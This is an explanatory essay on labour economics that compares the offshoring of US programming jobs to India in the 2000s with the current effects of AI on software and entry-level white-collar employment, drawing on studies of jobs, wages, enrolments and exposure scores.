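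| Companies | 1995 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| With IT staff in India | 44% | 36% |
| Without IT staff in India | 45% | 48% |

Companies with and without an Indian office started out almost the same. If tools or titles had been the main cause, the share should have fallen in both groups, but it rose slightly at companies without one. Tambe and Hitt still found a gap of about eight percentage points after adjusting for industry, company size, and the staff's education and experience. Offices in other countries had no such effect.

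The companies that went to India might have been ones that already wanted fewer programmers, which would produce the same pattern. Tambe and Hitt found little sign of this, because a company's mix of staff in 1990 barely predicted whether it later had an Indian office. They also used security clearances as a test, since companies cannot send secret work abroad. In business services, an industry that includes computer services, 47% of IT staff at firms with much secret work had jobs of a kind that is easy to move abroad, compared with 38% at other firms. Firms with government secrets also differ from others in other ways, but the result is hard to explain by differences in tools or job titles.

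A falling share does not always mean lost jobs. A company with 1,000 American IT workers and the average share of them in easily moved jobs would have had 440 such jobs in 1995 and 360 in 2006, a loss of 80. If its IT staff had grown to 1,250 by 2006, it would have had 450, ten more than in 1995. Tambe and Hitt measured only shares, so they could not tell how often each case occurred.

Contractors seem to have lost more than permanent staff. Hourly workers, many of them contractors, made up a smaller share of the IT workforce at companies with Indian offices. The difference was two to three percentage points, equal to about a sixth of those companies' hourly staff, but the estimate is only borderline significant. It is consistent with project costs, since offshore projects saved far more money when they replaced contractors than when they replaced employees. Contractors also did more of the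 pure programming, and companies could let them go without layoffs.

The change was clearest at companies such as banks and manufacturers, which employed IT staff to run their own systems. Tambe and Hitt found no significant effect in business services. They suggest that a firm selling IT services needs its technical staff near the people who deal with clients. At companies with Indian offices, the Americans who gained were those whose work involved other people or physical equipment, such as managers, sales staff and network administrators.

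### White-collar workers facing competition from India and China

Tambe and Hitt left out work that companies bought from suppliers such as Infosys. Liu and Trefler (2019) studied this trade in *A sorted tale of globalization*, looking at services that Americans bought from unrelated firms in India and China.

The details come from a longer draft, Liu and Trefler (2017). They linked official import figures for ten types of service, such as computing, finance and law, to the occupations that do the same work in the United States. They then used the Current Population Survey to find people who had responded in March of two consecutive years. This gave them 38,719 workers in occupations open to foreign competition, about half of them with college degrees. They could see whether each worker had changed occupation, become unemployed, or earned more or less than the year before.

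Liu and Trefler separated moves to occupations that generally pay less from moves to occupations that generally pay more. The table shows their estimates of how ten years of rising imports changed the yearly rate of each kind of move.

| Outcome | Before the rise in imports | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to a lower-paying occupation | 21% | 28% |
| Moved to a higher-paying occupation | 17% | 23% |
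| White-collar unemployment rate | 3.0% | 3.5% |

The survey sometimes records an unchanged job differently in the second year, so the true rates of moving are probably lower than the measured ones. This error should affect changes in these rates less than the rates themselves. Liu and Trefler could not measure the effect on unemployment precisely.

Imports reduced the average pay of white-collar workers by only 1%. But people who moved to lower-paying occupations earned 15% less, and people who became unemployed earned 47% less, partly because they went weeks without pay. The average changed little because most people stayed in their occupations and others moved to higher-paying ones, gaining about 13% in the 2017 draft.

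Workers who moved to lower-paying occupations had less schooling than those who stayed, and workers who moved to higher-paying ones had more. Those who moved down entered occupations that paid similar workers about 22% less, but their own pay fell by only about 13% from one year to the next. Liu and Trefler conclude that workers sort themselves into occupations that suit them. Those who moved down had probably been less suited to the higher-paying work than those who stayed.

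The exact numbers are uncertain. In the 2017 draft, imports raised downward moves by 3.4 percentage points, about half the published estimate, and had almost no effect on upward moves. The import figures come from the same government surveys that badly undercounted India's sales, although this affects growth rates less than totals if the undercount stayed about the same size. If imports had disrupted the exposed occupations this much, job changes should have become more common in them than in sheltered white-collar ones, but Liu and Trefler found no sign of this.

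The finding that a few people bore large losses is more secure. It appeared in both versions, and in the draft it held when Liu and Trefler excluded 2000 and 2001, the years around the end of the technology boom. Because their sample includes accountants and financial analysts, the results describe exposed office workers in general and may not fit programmers as well.

### Programmers who lost their jobs

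In *How Offshoring Affects IT Workers*, Tambe and Hitt (2010) analysed a late-2007 survey of 6,704 American employees in many occupations and about 3,000 hiring managers. About 8% of the IT workers reported that offshoring had displaced them at some point, about twice the rate among other workers. If most offshoring began around 2000, that is roughly 1% a year, compared with the 10% to 15% of IT staff who left their jobs each year for all reasons.

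The 8% is roughly consistent with the estimates based on Indian job growth. The United States had about 3.1 million full-time computer and mathematical employees in 2007, and 8% of them is about 250,000 people, or 31,000 a year over eight years. Baily and Lawrence's figures for 2000 to 2003 imply a loss of 22,000 to 45,000 software jobs a year. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods have almost nothing in common, though they define IT workers differently.

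The survey probably understates the losses. It reached only people who had full-time jobs in 2007, so it missed programmers who were still out of work or had retired early. A former programmer who had become a teacher would count as a displaced teacher. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether offshoring had displaced them. The job site CareerBuilder paid for the research, according to Computerworld's *IT workers hit hardest by offshore outsourcing, survey finds*, but the company had no obvious interest in a high or low number.

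Older IT workers were more likely to be displaced, and age was the only characteristic Tambe and Hitt measured that clearly affected IT workers' risk. Across all occupations, higher-paid employees were slightly less likely to lose their jobs, although replacing them would have saved companies more. Tambe and Hitt think this is because companies found their education and experience harder to replace. That doesn't explain the greater risk to older programmers, who usually have more experience. One possibility is that much of their experience was in older systems, whose maintenance was going to India.

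Some displaced workers stayed with their employer in a new position. Companies were more likely to reassign people whose work had involved dealing with others. A programmer who had spent years working alone from specifications was therefore easier to replace and less likely to be reassigned.

Less is known about what dismissed programmers earned later. Research that Liu and Trefler cite suggests that five years in an occupation raises a worker's pay by 12% to 20%, because some skills are useful only in that occupation. A programmer who left programming would have lost much of that gain even if he found work quickly. Another study they cite put the long-term losses of displaced workers at up to 25%. John Bauman, the protest-group founder, took a larger pay cut of 40%.

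Neither the 2007 survey nor Liu and Trefler's data followed the same programmers for more than a year, so neither shows how many later returned to software. The recovery after 2003 gave programmers some opportunities to return, and the share of jobs that could easily be moved abroad was rising at companies without Indian offices. Oldenski reports that retraining programmes have reduced the losses of workers displaced by trade, but would have to be much larger to reach everyone affected.

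### Foreign computer scientists in the United States

Campaigners such as Norman Matloff blamed visas more than work sent to India. The immigrant share of American computer scientists with a bachelor's or master's degree did rise, from 11% in 1990 to 19% in 2000, according to *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the United States* (Bound, Khanna and Morales, 2018). Immigrants filled about 30% of the jobs the field added during the internet boom.

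Bound and two colleagues used a mathematical model of the economy from 1994 to 2001 to estimate how this immigration affected Americans. In their model, Americans can choose whether to study computer science and can later move into or out of the field, while companies hire as many foreigners as the visa limit allows. The economists chose settings that made the model reproduce actual pay, employment and degrees, then calculated what would have happened without the immigration.

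Bound and colleagues found that without immigration, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001, and 6.1% to 10.8% more Americans would have worked in the field. In their model, most of the Americans missing from the field had chosen other occupations and were not unemployed. The losses came during a boom in which the median computer worker's pay rose by 18% after inflation between 1990 and 2000, so immigration slowed the rise in pay but did not cause a fall.

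Other Americans gained from immigration. It raised the output of information-technology goods by 1.9% to 2.5% and lowered their prices. Technology companies earned substantially higher profits, and workers whose skills complemented those of computer scientists earned more. Americans as a whole were better off, although American computer scientists were worse off.

Two simplifications bias these estimates in opposite directions. Bound and colleagues credited computer scientists with all the growth in the technology industry's productivity, which exaggerates how much each immigrant's work increased demand for more computer scientists and so understates the harm to Americans. They also assumed that companies could not send work abroad. Glennon found that companies that could not get visas hired abroad instead, so keeping foreigners out would have given Americans fewer extra jobs than the model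 predicts.

These results give some support to Matloff's complaint, because American computer workers did lose something to visa holders, but not to his prediction that programming would die out as an American profession.

### Students who stayed away from computer science

The slump also led fewer students to choose computer science. Departments that grant doctorates had 15,958 new computer science majors in the autumn of 2000 and 7,915 in the autumn of 2007, according to the Computing Research Association's yearly Taulbee Survey (*Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07*, 2008). The lowest count was 7,798, in 2006.

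The decline extended beyond doctorate-granting departments, which produced a little under 30% of American computer science bachelor's degrees, according to CRA's *Drop in CS Bachelor's Degree Production* (2006). A national survey of new college students found that the share intending to study computer science fell by 70% between 2000 and 2005. By 2004, interest among women had dropped to levels last seen in the early 1970s.

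The dot-com bust started this decline. By the autumn of 2004 the number of new computer science majors had fallen for four years in a row, according to CRA's *Interest in CS as a Major Drops Among Incoming Freshmen* (2005). The first two falls came when newspapers rarely mentioned outsourcing, before BusinessWeek's "Is Your Job Next?" cover in February 2003. Students avoid computing whenever jobs are scarce, and their interest had also peaked and collapsed in the 1980s, when India exported almost no software.

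The fear of offshoring probably made the decline in enrolments deeper or longer. Vardi, who helped lead the ACM's study of offshoring, recalled that parents and students came to believe the field had no future, and that enrolments already hit by the crash "took another dive". Computerwoche's *Career watch* quotes David Patterson, the ACM's president at the time of its report, as saying that talented people were not considering computer science because they had "the wrong facts". Both men represented the profession and wanted more students, so they had reason to blame the decline on mistaken beliefs.

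The timing gives some support to the view that fear of losing jobs to India kept students out of computer science. Using government data, the ACM counted more than 3 million American information-technology jobs in May 2004, more than in 2000, according to the personnel-management magazine Workforce. In the household survey, employment was also rising but did not recover until 2007. Yet the number of new computer science majors stayed at about half its 2000 level from 2005 to 2007. Students may have been reacting late to the bust or believing the headlines about India, and enrolment figures alone cannot show which. The bust probably explains most of the fall in new majors up to 2003, and the fear is a more plausible reason for the slow recovery after that.

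Doctorate-granting departments had about 8,000 fewer new computer science majors a year in 2005 to 2007 than in 2000. If all other departments had shrunk as much, the national shortfall would have been about 27,000 a year, similar to the number of American software jobs lost to India each year at the start of the decade. This is an upper limit on the effect of the slump, because 2000 was the peak of a boom and some of the missing students would have dropped out or been poor programmers.

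A student who chose a subject other than computer science in the autumn of 2004 would have graduated in 2008, during a recession. In the ten years after the recession, employers nearly doubled the number of full-time developers. By 2019, when she was in her early thirties, the median developer earned about twice as much as the median full-time employee. The gap between developers and other graduates was smaller, so her choice may not have lowered her earnings by that much.

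Employers filled many of the new developer jobs with people who had studied in other countries or in other fields. Immigrants rose from 19% of degree-holding computer scientists in the United States in 2000 to 28% in 2010, according to Bound and colleagues. The immigrant share also rose in other sciences and engineering, from 13% to 18%, so the shortage of American computer science students can explain only part of the increase.

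## What the offshoring case can and cannot say about AI and software jobs

People who doubt that AI will replace American software workers often point out that forecasters once expected Indian workers to do so. *Is AI the new offshoring in software?* sets out the argument. Predictions of mass offshoring frightened programmers, but the number of American technology jobs nearly doubled between the late 1990s and the early 2010s.

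In the household survey, the United States had only 5% more full-time computer and mathematical employees in 2010 than in 2000, and the number did not reach double its 2000 level until 2025. Employment stayed below its peak for seven years, and employment in one occupation, programming, never recovered.

### Who uses the comparison and who rejects it

Many of the people who compare AI with offshoring are developers. *Copilot Is Outsourcing 2.0* (Blodgett, 2025) likens the enthusiasm for Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, to executives' earlier hopes of replacing their engineers with cheaper people abroad. Those executives learned that engineers were not "fungible code-typing machines". *The GPU Is the New Bangalore*, by a developer who blogs as Ayende, compares sending requirements to an AI model with sending them to an offshore team. Customers got good results from offshoring if they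 wrote precise specifications, divided the work into small pieces and read the code that came back.

*We've Seen This Before*, a post on the software company blog atomicdotdev, adds that companies took about 15 years to settle on keeping architects and product managers in America while sending much of the coding and testing abroad. The company, which sells tools for managing AI-written code, expects AI to lead to a similar division of work.

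These writers argue that employers in both periods looked at the price of writing code and overlooked the rest of the job. This argument does not depend on AI being bad at programming.

*Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction* (Cappelli, 2026) draws on a longer history, citing exhibitors' 1964 promise of household robots and forecasts that truck drivers would be obsolete by 2019. Cappelli, a professor of management, expects AI's main benefit to be new products rather than smaller payrolls.

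The case against comparing AI with offshoring is that offshoring mostly moved work rather than reducing it. A bank that sent its programming to Bangalore still needed about as many programmers, but they were in India. Gupta argues in *AI vs. Outsourcing* that AI instead reduces the human work a task needs, so no other country gains the jobs.

The economist Anton Korinek predicts that if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution" that eventually rewards workers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes him alongside Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who thought AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses. By mid-2026 he was saying that AI would replace large parts of jobs instead of whole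 ones, according to Newport, in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs*. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. Both men sell AI, so they have a commercial interest in both the warnings and the reassurances.

Korinek's argument is hard to rebut with the offshoring case. American software employment could grow while coding moved to India because Americans were still needed for the remaining tasks. If AI could do every task, cheaper software would create no extra work for people. The precedent's relevance therefore depends on which tasks still need people, and for how long.

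### Specifying and checking the work

AI removes several of the obstacles that kept software work in the United States. A question to another continent could hold up a programmer for days, while an AI agent replies in minutes at any hour. Using AI also avoids the visas and travel involved in offshoring, and the loss of knowledge about a system when workers leave for better-paid jobs.

Somebody must still say what the software should do and check the result. A vague request to an AI agent fails much as a vague specification sent to India does. Companies also face a cost like that of handing work to a supplier. Cappelli's workplace research suggests that the largest expense is configuring AI for an organisation and keeping it up to date, and that most of this expense comes before any savings.

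*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and testing and taking responsibility for the result. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, argue that AI has shrunk only the middle layer. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software.

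These two numbers allow a rough estimate of coding's share of the work. If AI made coding eight times faster and changed nothing else, coding had been about 26% of the work, because a 30% rise in releases means that each release took 77% as long as before (1 ÷ 1.3). Earlier surveys put the share anywhere from 9% to 61%. With a 26% share, even instant coding would let the same developers release only 36% more than they did without AI. The calculation treats lines of code as a measure of speed, although AI may just write longer programs.

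The result is very different if AI also speeds up the other layers. If coding were instant and AI halved the time for everything else, the same developers would release 2.7 times as much. Agents can now often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, including finding bugs and testing fixes as well as writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI will not remove the outer layers, because companies choose what to build and can insist that a person be accountable for it. They also expect people to move to harder decisions as AI takes over the easier ones.

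The offshoring case only partly supports their argument. Clients mostly kept the decisions about what software should do, but other work that had once seemed tied to the client moved to India when suppliers became better at it and communications improved.

Developers still report a lot of checking. In SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions with AI agents that programmers agreed to log, only 44% of the agents' code survived into the finished work. The programmers asked for help understanding existing code more often than they asked for new code (19% of requests against 13%). Narayanan and Kapoor warn that these volunteers may not be typical. Agents have also improved since.

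### The price of Indian programmers and the price of AI

Growing demand for Indian engineers pushed up their pay, which limited offshoring. An AI model has no wages to rise as more customers use it. Once a company has trained the model, it can run as many copies as its computers can handle, while India needed about 25 years to build a technology workforce of six million.

The cost and supply of computing also limit the spread of AI. Adam Ozimek, who tested Blinder's offshorability scores, is now chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation. In its *AI versus the China Shock* (2026), he and two colleagues report that prices of information-processing equipment were rising at their fastest pace since 1959. Political opposition was also slowing the construction of data centres. Cappelli adds that electricity is becoming more expensive and that six companies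 supply the models behind almost 80% of the market, so he doubts that AI will inevitably become cheaper.

AI work can get cheaper even if computers become more expensive, because the price of a task also depends on how much computing it takes. If hardware prices rise by 20% while better models halve the computing needed for a task, its cost falls by 40%. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* therefore compares entry-level salaries with an "ever-reducing" cost of running AI. It also agrees with the optimists that slow, inefficient organisations delay job losses.

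The comparison between offshoring and AI is weakest on how costs change over time. Indian pay rose because Indian engineers had other choices, and it was never likely to fall again, so a company that waited in 2004 could expect the savings from offshoring to shrink. Equipment shortages can delay AI for some years, but building more equipment can relieve them, and a company that waits now can expect AI to do more for the same money.

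### Routine coding and junior jobs

With both offshoring and AI, coding from a finished specification was the easiest work to hand over. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is speeding up the long decline of programmers relative to engineers. In March 2025, Rogelberg reported that Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution thought the rise in programmers' unemployment looked "at least partly" like an early effect of AI. But the number of full-time programmers rose that year, so the figures do not show a steady collapse.

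AI seems to affect young workers most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a Stanford University study (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026), found that employment had fallen among young Americans in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Among experienced workers, employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. The study also used records of how people use Anthropic's AI, Claude. Employment among young workers fell in occupations where people mostly gave Claude whole tasks, but not in those where people mostly used it to help with their own work.

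The prospect of AI doing junior programming work revives Norman Matloff's 2004 argument that a country that gave up junior programming jobs would later run out of senior people. That did not happen after offshoring. American employers kept hiring beginners as developers, and they also recruited immigrants, some of whom had learned the trade in India. Junior work that moved to Bangalore still gave programmers there practice that nobody gets when an AI agent does the work, so employers could face a shortage of experienced people this time.

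### Whether customers would buy enough software

In the earlier example of a company that sent 30% of its tasks to India, American jobs recovered only if the price elasticity of demand was about 1.8. The table repeats the calculation for AI, assuming that AI does a task for a tenth of what an American costs and that the company again passes on the whole saving.

| Case | Share of tasks handed over | Fall in price | Software sales needed to keep the same number of jobs | Elasticity needed |
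|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, at 40% of American cost | 30% | 18% | 1.4 times as much | 1.8 |
| AI, at 10% of American cost | 30% | 27% | 1.4 times as much | 1.1 |
| AI, at 10% of American cost | 80% | 72% | 5 times as much | 1.3 |

The required elasticity is lower for AI than for offshoring because AI saves more on each task, so prices can fall further and attract more customers. This supports the optimists. But in the last row, customers must buy five times as much software, and nobody knows whether an elasticity that holds for a modest price cut would hold for one of 72%. The extra software must also need as much human work per unit as the first batch did. If AI takes over more tasks while sales are growing, customers will have to buy even more.

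Narayanan and Kapoor believe that demand for software, unlike demand for food, is nowhere near its limit. People eat only slightly more when food gets cheaper, so machines replaced most farm workers. But the amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. People are already using AI to make small programs that nobody would have paid a developer to write.

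Those programs are evidence of demand for software but not necessarily for developers, since many of the people who make them are not developers. Some forecasters expect lawyers, for example, to build legal software themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because the inventors of FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL raised similar hopes, and professionals ended up doing most of the work. But those languages still required users to learn programming, while an AI agent accepts instructions in ordinary English.

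After 2000, new uses for software, such as websites and phone apps, seem to have raised American employment more than the low price of Indian code did. AI products may become another such use. The offshoring case shows that demand for software can grow enormously, but offshoring did not produce the iPhone, and nothing guarantees that a similar invention will arrive at the right time.

### Software hiring since 2022

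As in 2001, hiring slumped around the time a new threat to jobs appeared. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, then interest rates rose in 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a study by Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began earlier in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

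Employment in computing has since grown and was still growing in the third quarter of 2026. New York Times columnist Ezra Klein wrote that demand for software engineers was "booming" even though AI had become so good at coding, in a column reprinted in the May 2026 blog post *"This time, it's different" doesn't just apply to financial crises*.

Employment of software engineers has grown since ChatGPT's release, but economists at the Federal Reserve, whose study Narayanan and Kapoor describe, estimated that it would have grown about three percentage points a year faster without AI. With about two million developers, that means roughly 60,000 fewer jobs added each year. Between 2000 and 2003, the United States lost an estimated 22,000 to 45,000 software jobs a year to India, or about 1.6% to 3.2% of the programmers and developers employed in 2000. By these estimates, AI is already slowing employment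 about as much as offshoring did at its worst. The Federal Reserve's method does not count people who left to work for themselves, so the true effect may be smaller.

Layoff announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder cited AI, but Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% because AI was already doing the work. People also blamed offshoring for layoffs that had other causes, though executives had less reason to advertise offshoring than they now have to advertise AI.

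Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to tick a box if automation or AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, or 0.2%, compared with the 1.6% that employers attributed to offshoring in 2004. Neither count includes jobs lost when companies stop hiring beginners, because companies do not have to report that.

### Tests of AI exposure scores

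Economists now score occupations for exposure to AI much as Blinder scored them for offshorability. The most widely used scores come from Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, who had human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4 judge whether AI, sometimes with extra software, could at least halve the time a task takes. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that pass this test. Like Blinder's index, the score measures what could happen, and a task that takes half the time may still need a person.

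Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five such measures in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the measures differed most on the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Measures of what AI could do consistently showed higher exposure than measures of what workers use it for. Blinder and his second judge also had trouble agreeing on how to rank the jobs that could move offshore.

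Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether exposure predicts job loss. They used records from the payroll processor ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and followed the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by Eloundou's scores. The table shows how employment changed from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

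| Workers | Change in employment by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of other young workers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers were hiring fewer young people for the exposed jobs but were not dismissing more of them, which would explain why layoff records show so little effect.

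The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations and technology companies, so a slump in software alone cannot explain it. Adjusting for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates barely changed the gap, but adjusting for education changed it more. In the sample that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, but only nine points behind when the economists compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates. Either AI is hurting graduates in particular, or graduates are having a bad few years for some other reason. Employment in the most and least exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused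 the gap.

Other economists find less harm from AI. According to Brookings, Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the Current Population Survey and found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. The survey is public but too small for a close look at workers in their early twenties. Goldschlag is one of Ozimek's two co-authors at the Economic Innovation Group. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes another study, in which economists compared each local industry with the same industry in other states and found "essentially the opposite" of job losses from AI.

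These results can all be right, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Tests of offshorability were similarly mixed. Ozimek's broad comparison of occupations found no relation, while Tambe and Hitt's closer study of companies with Indian offices found one. Exposure scores predict where employers will cut back on beginners better than they predict an occupation's total employment.

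### Forrester's forecast for 2030

Forrester, which had forecast the loss of 3.3 million service jobs to offshoring, predicted in *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* (January 2026) that AI and automation would eliminate 6% of American jobs, or 10.4 million, by 2030. It also expected AI to assist workers in another 20% of jobs, and said software developers, junior staff and customer-service workers were under the most pressure.

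Forrester's AI forecast of 10.4 million lost jobs in five years works out to about 173,000 a month, eight times the average pace in its 2004 offshoring forecast. Forrester still presented the AI forecast as reassurance, under a headline that called fears of a jobs apocalypse overstated. American employers eliminate about 30 million jobs a year through layoffs and closures, according to Ozimek and his colleagues, so the forecast AI losses would add about 7% to normal losses, compared with less than 1% for the forecast offshoring losses.

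Economists and other experts predicted much slower job losses in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In a scenario of "rapid" progress, where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, they expected it to eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. Forrester expects a similar loss by 2030 while assuming only modest disruption. As with offshoring, these totals look more precise than the judgements behind them.

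### India's own exposure

India's IT companies sell the kind of work that AI does best, and they usually charge by the hour. If AI halves the hours a project takes, a supplier that keeps its rates earns half as much from it. By mid-September 2026 the Nifty IT index of Indian technology shares had fallen about 21% since the start of the year, more than twice as much as the wider market, Huxiu reported. Clients were pressing for lower prices and shorter contracts, and some were using AI to bring work back in-house.

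Export revenue has still kept growing, and suppliers are trying to stop charging for time. About 80% of Tata Consultancy Services' contracts for business services now tie payment to results, so the company can keep part of what it saves by using AI. Wipro says AI has freed capacity equal to 20,000 employees, which helps the company only if it finds other work for those people.

But leading suppliers have almost stopped adding staff. The Economist's *India's IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (August 2026) concluded that the industry was coping but life was harder for many graduates. According to Blessing's summary in *India's $315B AI Survival Thesis*, Indian executives say their clients' old systems are too messy for AI to handle easily and that clients overestimate what AI can do. Blessing thinks headcount and revenue reflect past contracts and are weak evidence about future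 ones.

Hanney and Kim (2026), in *Tomorrow's AI Won't Meet Today's World*, found that entry-level employment in Indian IT had fallen since ChatGPT came out. They tried to separate AI's effect on beginners from other changes in the Indian economy. Using India's official labour-force survey, they compared employment trends for workers aged 15 to 24 with those for workers aged 25 to 39 in industries exposed to AI, then subtracted the same difference in industries that AI hardly affects. Indian suppliers had also hired unusually many graduates during the pandemic, so part of the fall in IT jobs may have happened even without AI.

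Some Indian engineers now fear losing their jobs, as American programmers did in 2003. An Indian magazine interviewed a young engineer who still had her job but was using her savings to pay off her phone and scooter, because she no longer counted on her future salary. Others were borrowing as much as they could while they still had payslips to show the bank, according to Huxiu.

After 2000, American losses and Indian gains in programming jobs were of similar size. Today young software workers in both the United States and India are finding it harder to get a first job, which counts against a simple repeat of offshoring and is what we would expect if Gupta's argument is right. But weak demand in rich countries could also reduce hiring in both, so the decline does not prove that AI is the cause.

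### The factory jobs that went to China

While Americans were arguing about software jobs moving to India, Chinese factories were taking over much of the production of shoes, toys and furniture. Economists expected trade to help the country overall, with most displaced workers finding other jobs. That was roughly right for software, but in many manufacturing towns the jobs never came back and people stopped looking for work.

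Ozimek and his colleagues estimate that 6 million Americans, about 5% of the workforce, worked in the industries that Chinese imports hit hardest between 1991 and 2007. In footwear, imports rose by 77 percentage points as a share of American output. Estimates of the jobs lost to China range from 1 to 2 million. Over the following 16 years, low-paid workers in these industries lost about 1.2 years' worth of their original earnings compared with similar workers elsewhere, while the highest-paid third lost almost nothing.

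Manufacturing employment in March 2026 was still just over 27% lower than in March 2000, according to accessmacro's *AI Isn't Causing the World to Implode*. Trade and automation both contributed. Ozimek admits that he did not foresee the damage. In the Economic Innovation Group interview *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), he said most economists had expected lower pay for some workers, but not towns where people stayed out of work for years.

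Ozimek nevertheless thinks AI will do less harm than Chinese imports did. Most workers in the hardest-hit factories had no education beyond high school, while most workers highly exposed to AI have a college degree. Educated workers have usually found new jobs more easily, and more of them are willing to move. Exposure to AI is also spread more evenly across the country. The ten local labour markets most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, compared with 1.2 times for the ten most exposed to AI.

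Not everyone accepts the point about geography. Bhaskar Chakravorti's index puts 9.3 million American jobs at risk from AI, and he told Fortune (2026) that most of them were in a handful of metropolitan areas, including San Jose, Seattle and Boston. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since his index estimates job and income losses while Ozimek's measure counts exposed workers. Software workers are more geographically concentrated than exposed office workers in general, so a slump in software would hit San Jose much harder than the national averages suggest.

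The two trade precedents also differed in what Americans bought from abroad. Indian suppliers did some of the work of making software, but American companies still designed and sold the finished product, so making it cheaper could increase the work that remained. Chinese factories sold finished shoes, so an American shoe factory that closed had no remaining tasks to expand. Customers also did not start buying several times as many shoes.

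AI has both taken over tasks and replaced products. A developer who uses a coding agent hands over tasks. But students who ask a chatbot for help no longer pay Chegg, a homework-help company, and programmers who ask one no longer visit the advice site Stack Overflow. Narayanan and Kapoor report that both companies laid off staff because customers wanted their product less. If businesses began asking AI for finished software instead of buying it, American software companies would lose customers as the shoe factories did, and the growth in software jobs after offshoring would be a poor guide to what AI will do to those jobs.

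Ozimek and his colleagues concede that comparisons with Chinese imports, or with any other historical shock, would be pointless if AI quickly displaced most of the 27% of American workers for whom it could do at least half of their tasks. They think this worst case is unlikely because the computers would take time to build. They also think rapid economic growth and nationwide policies such as interest-rate cuts would help more in that case than they helped isolated factory towns.
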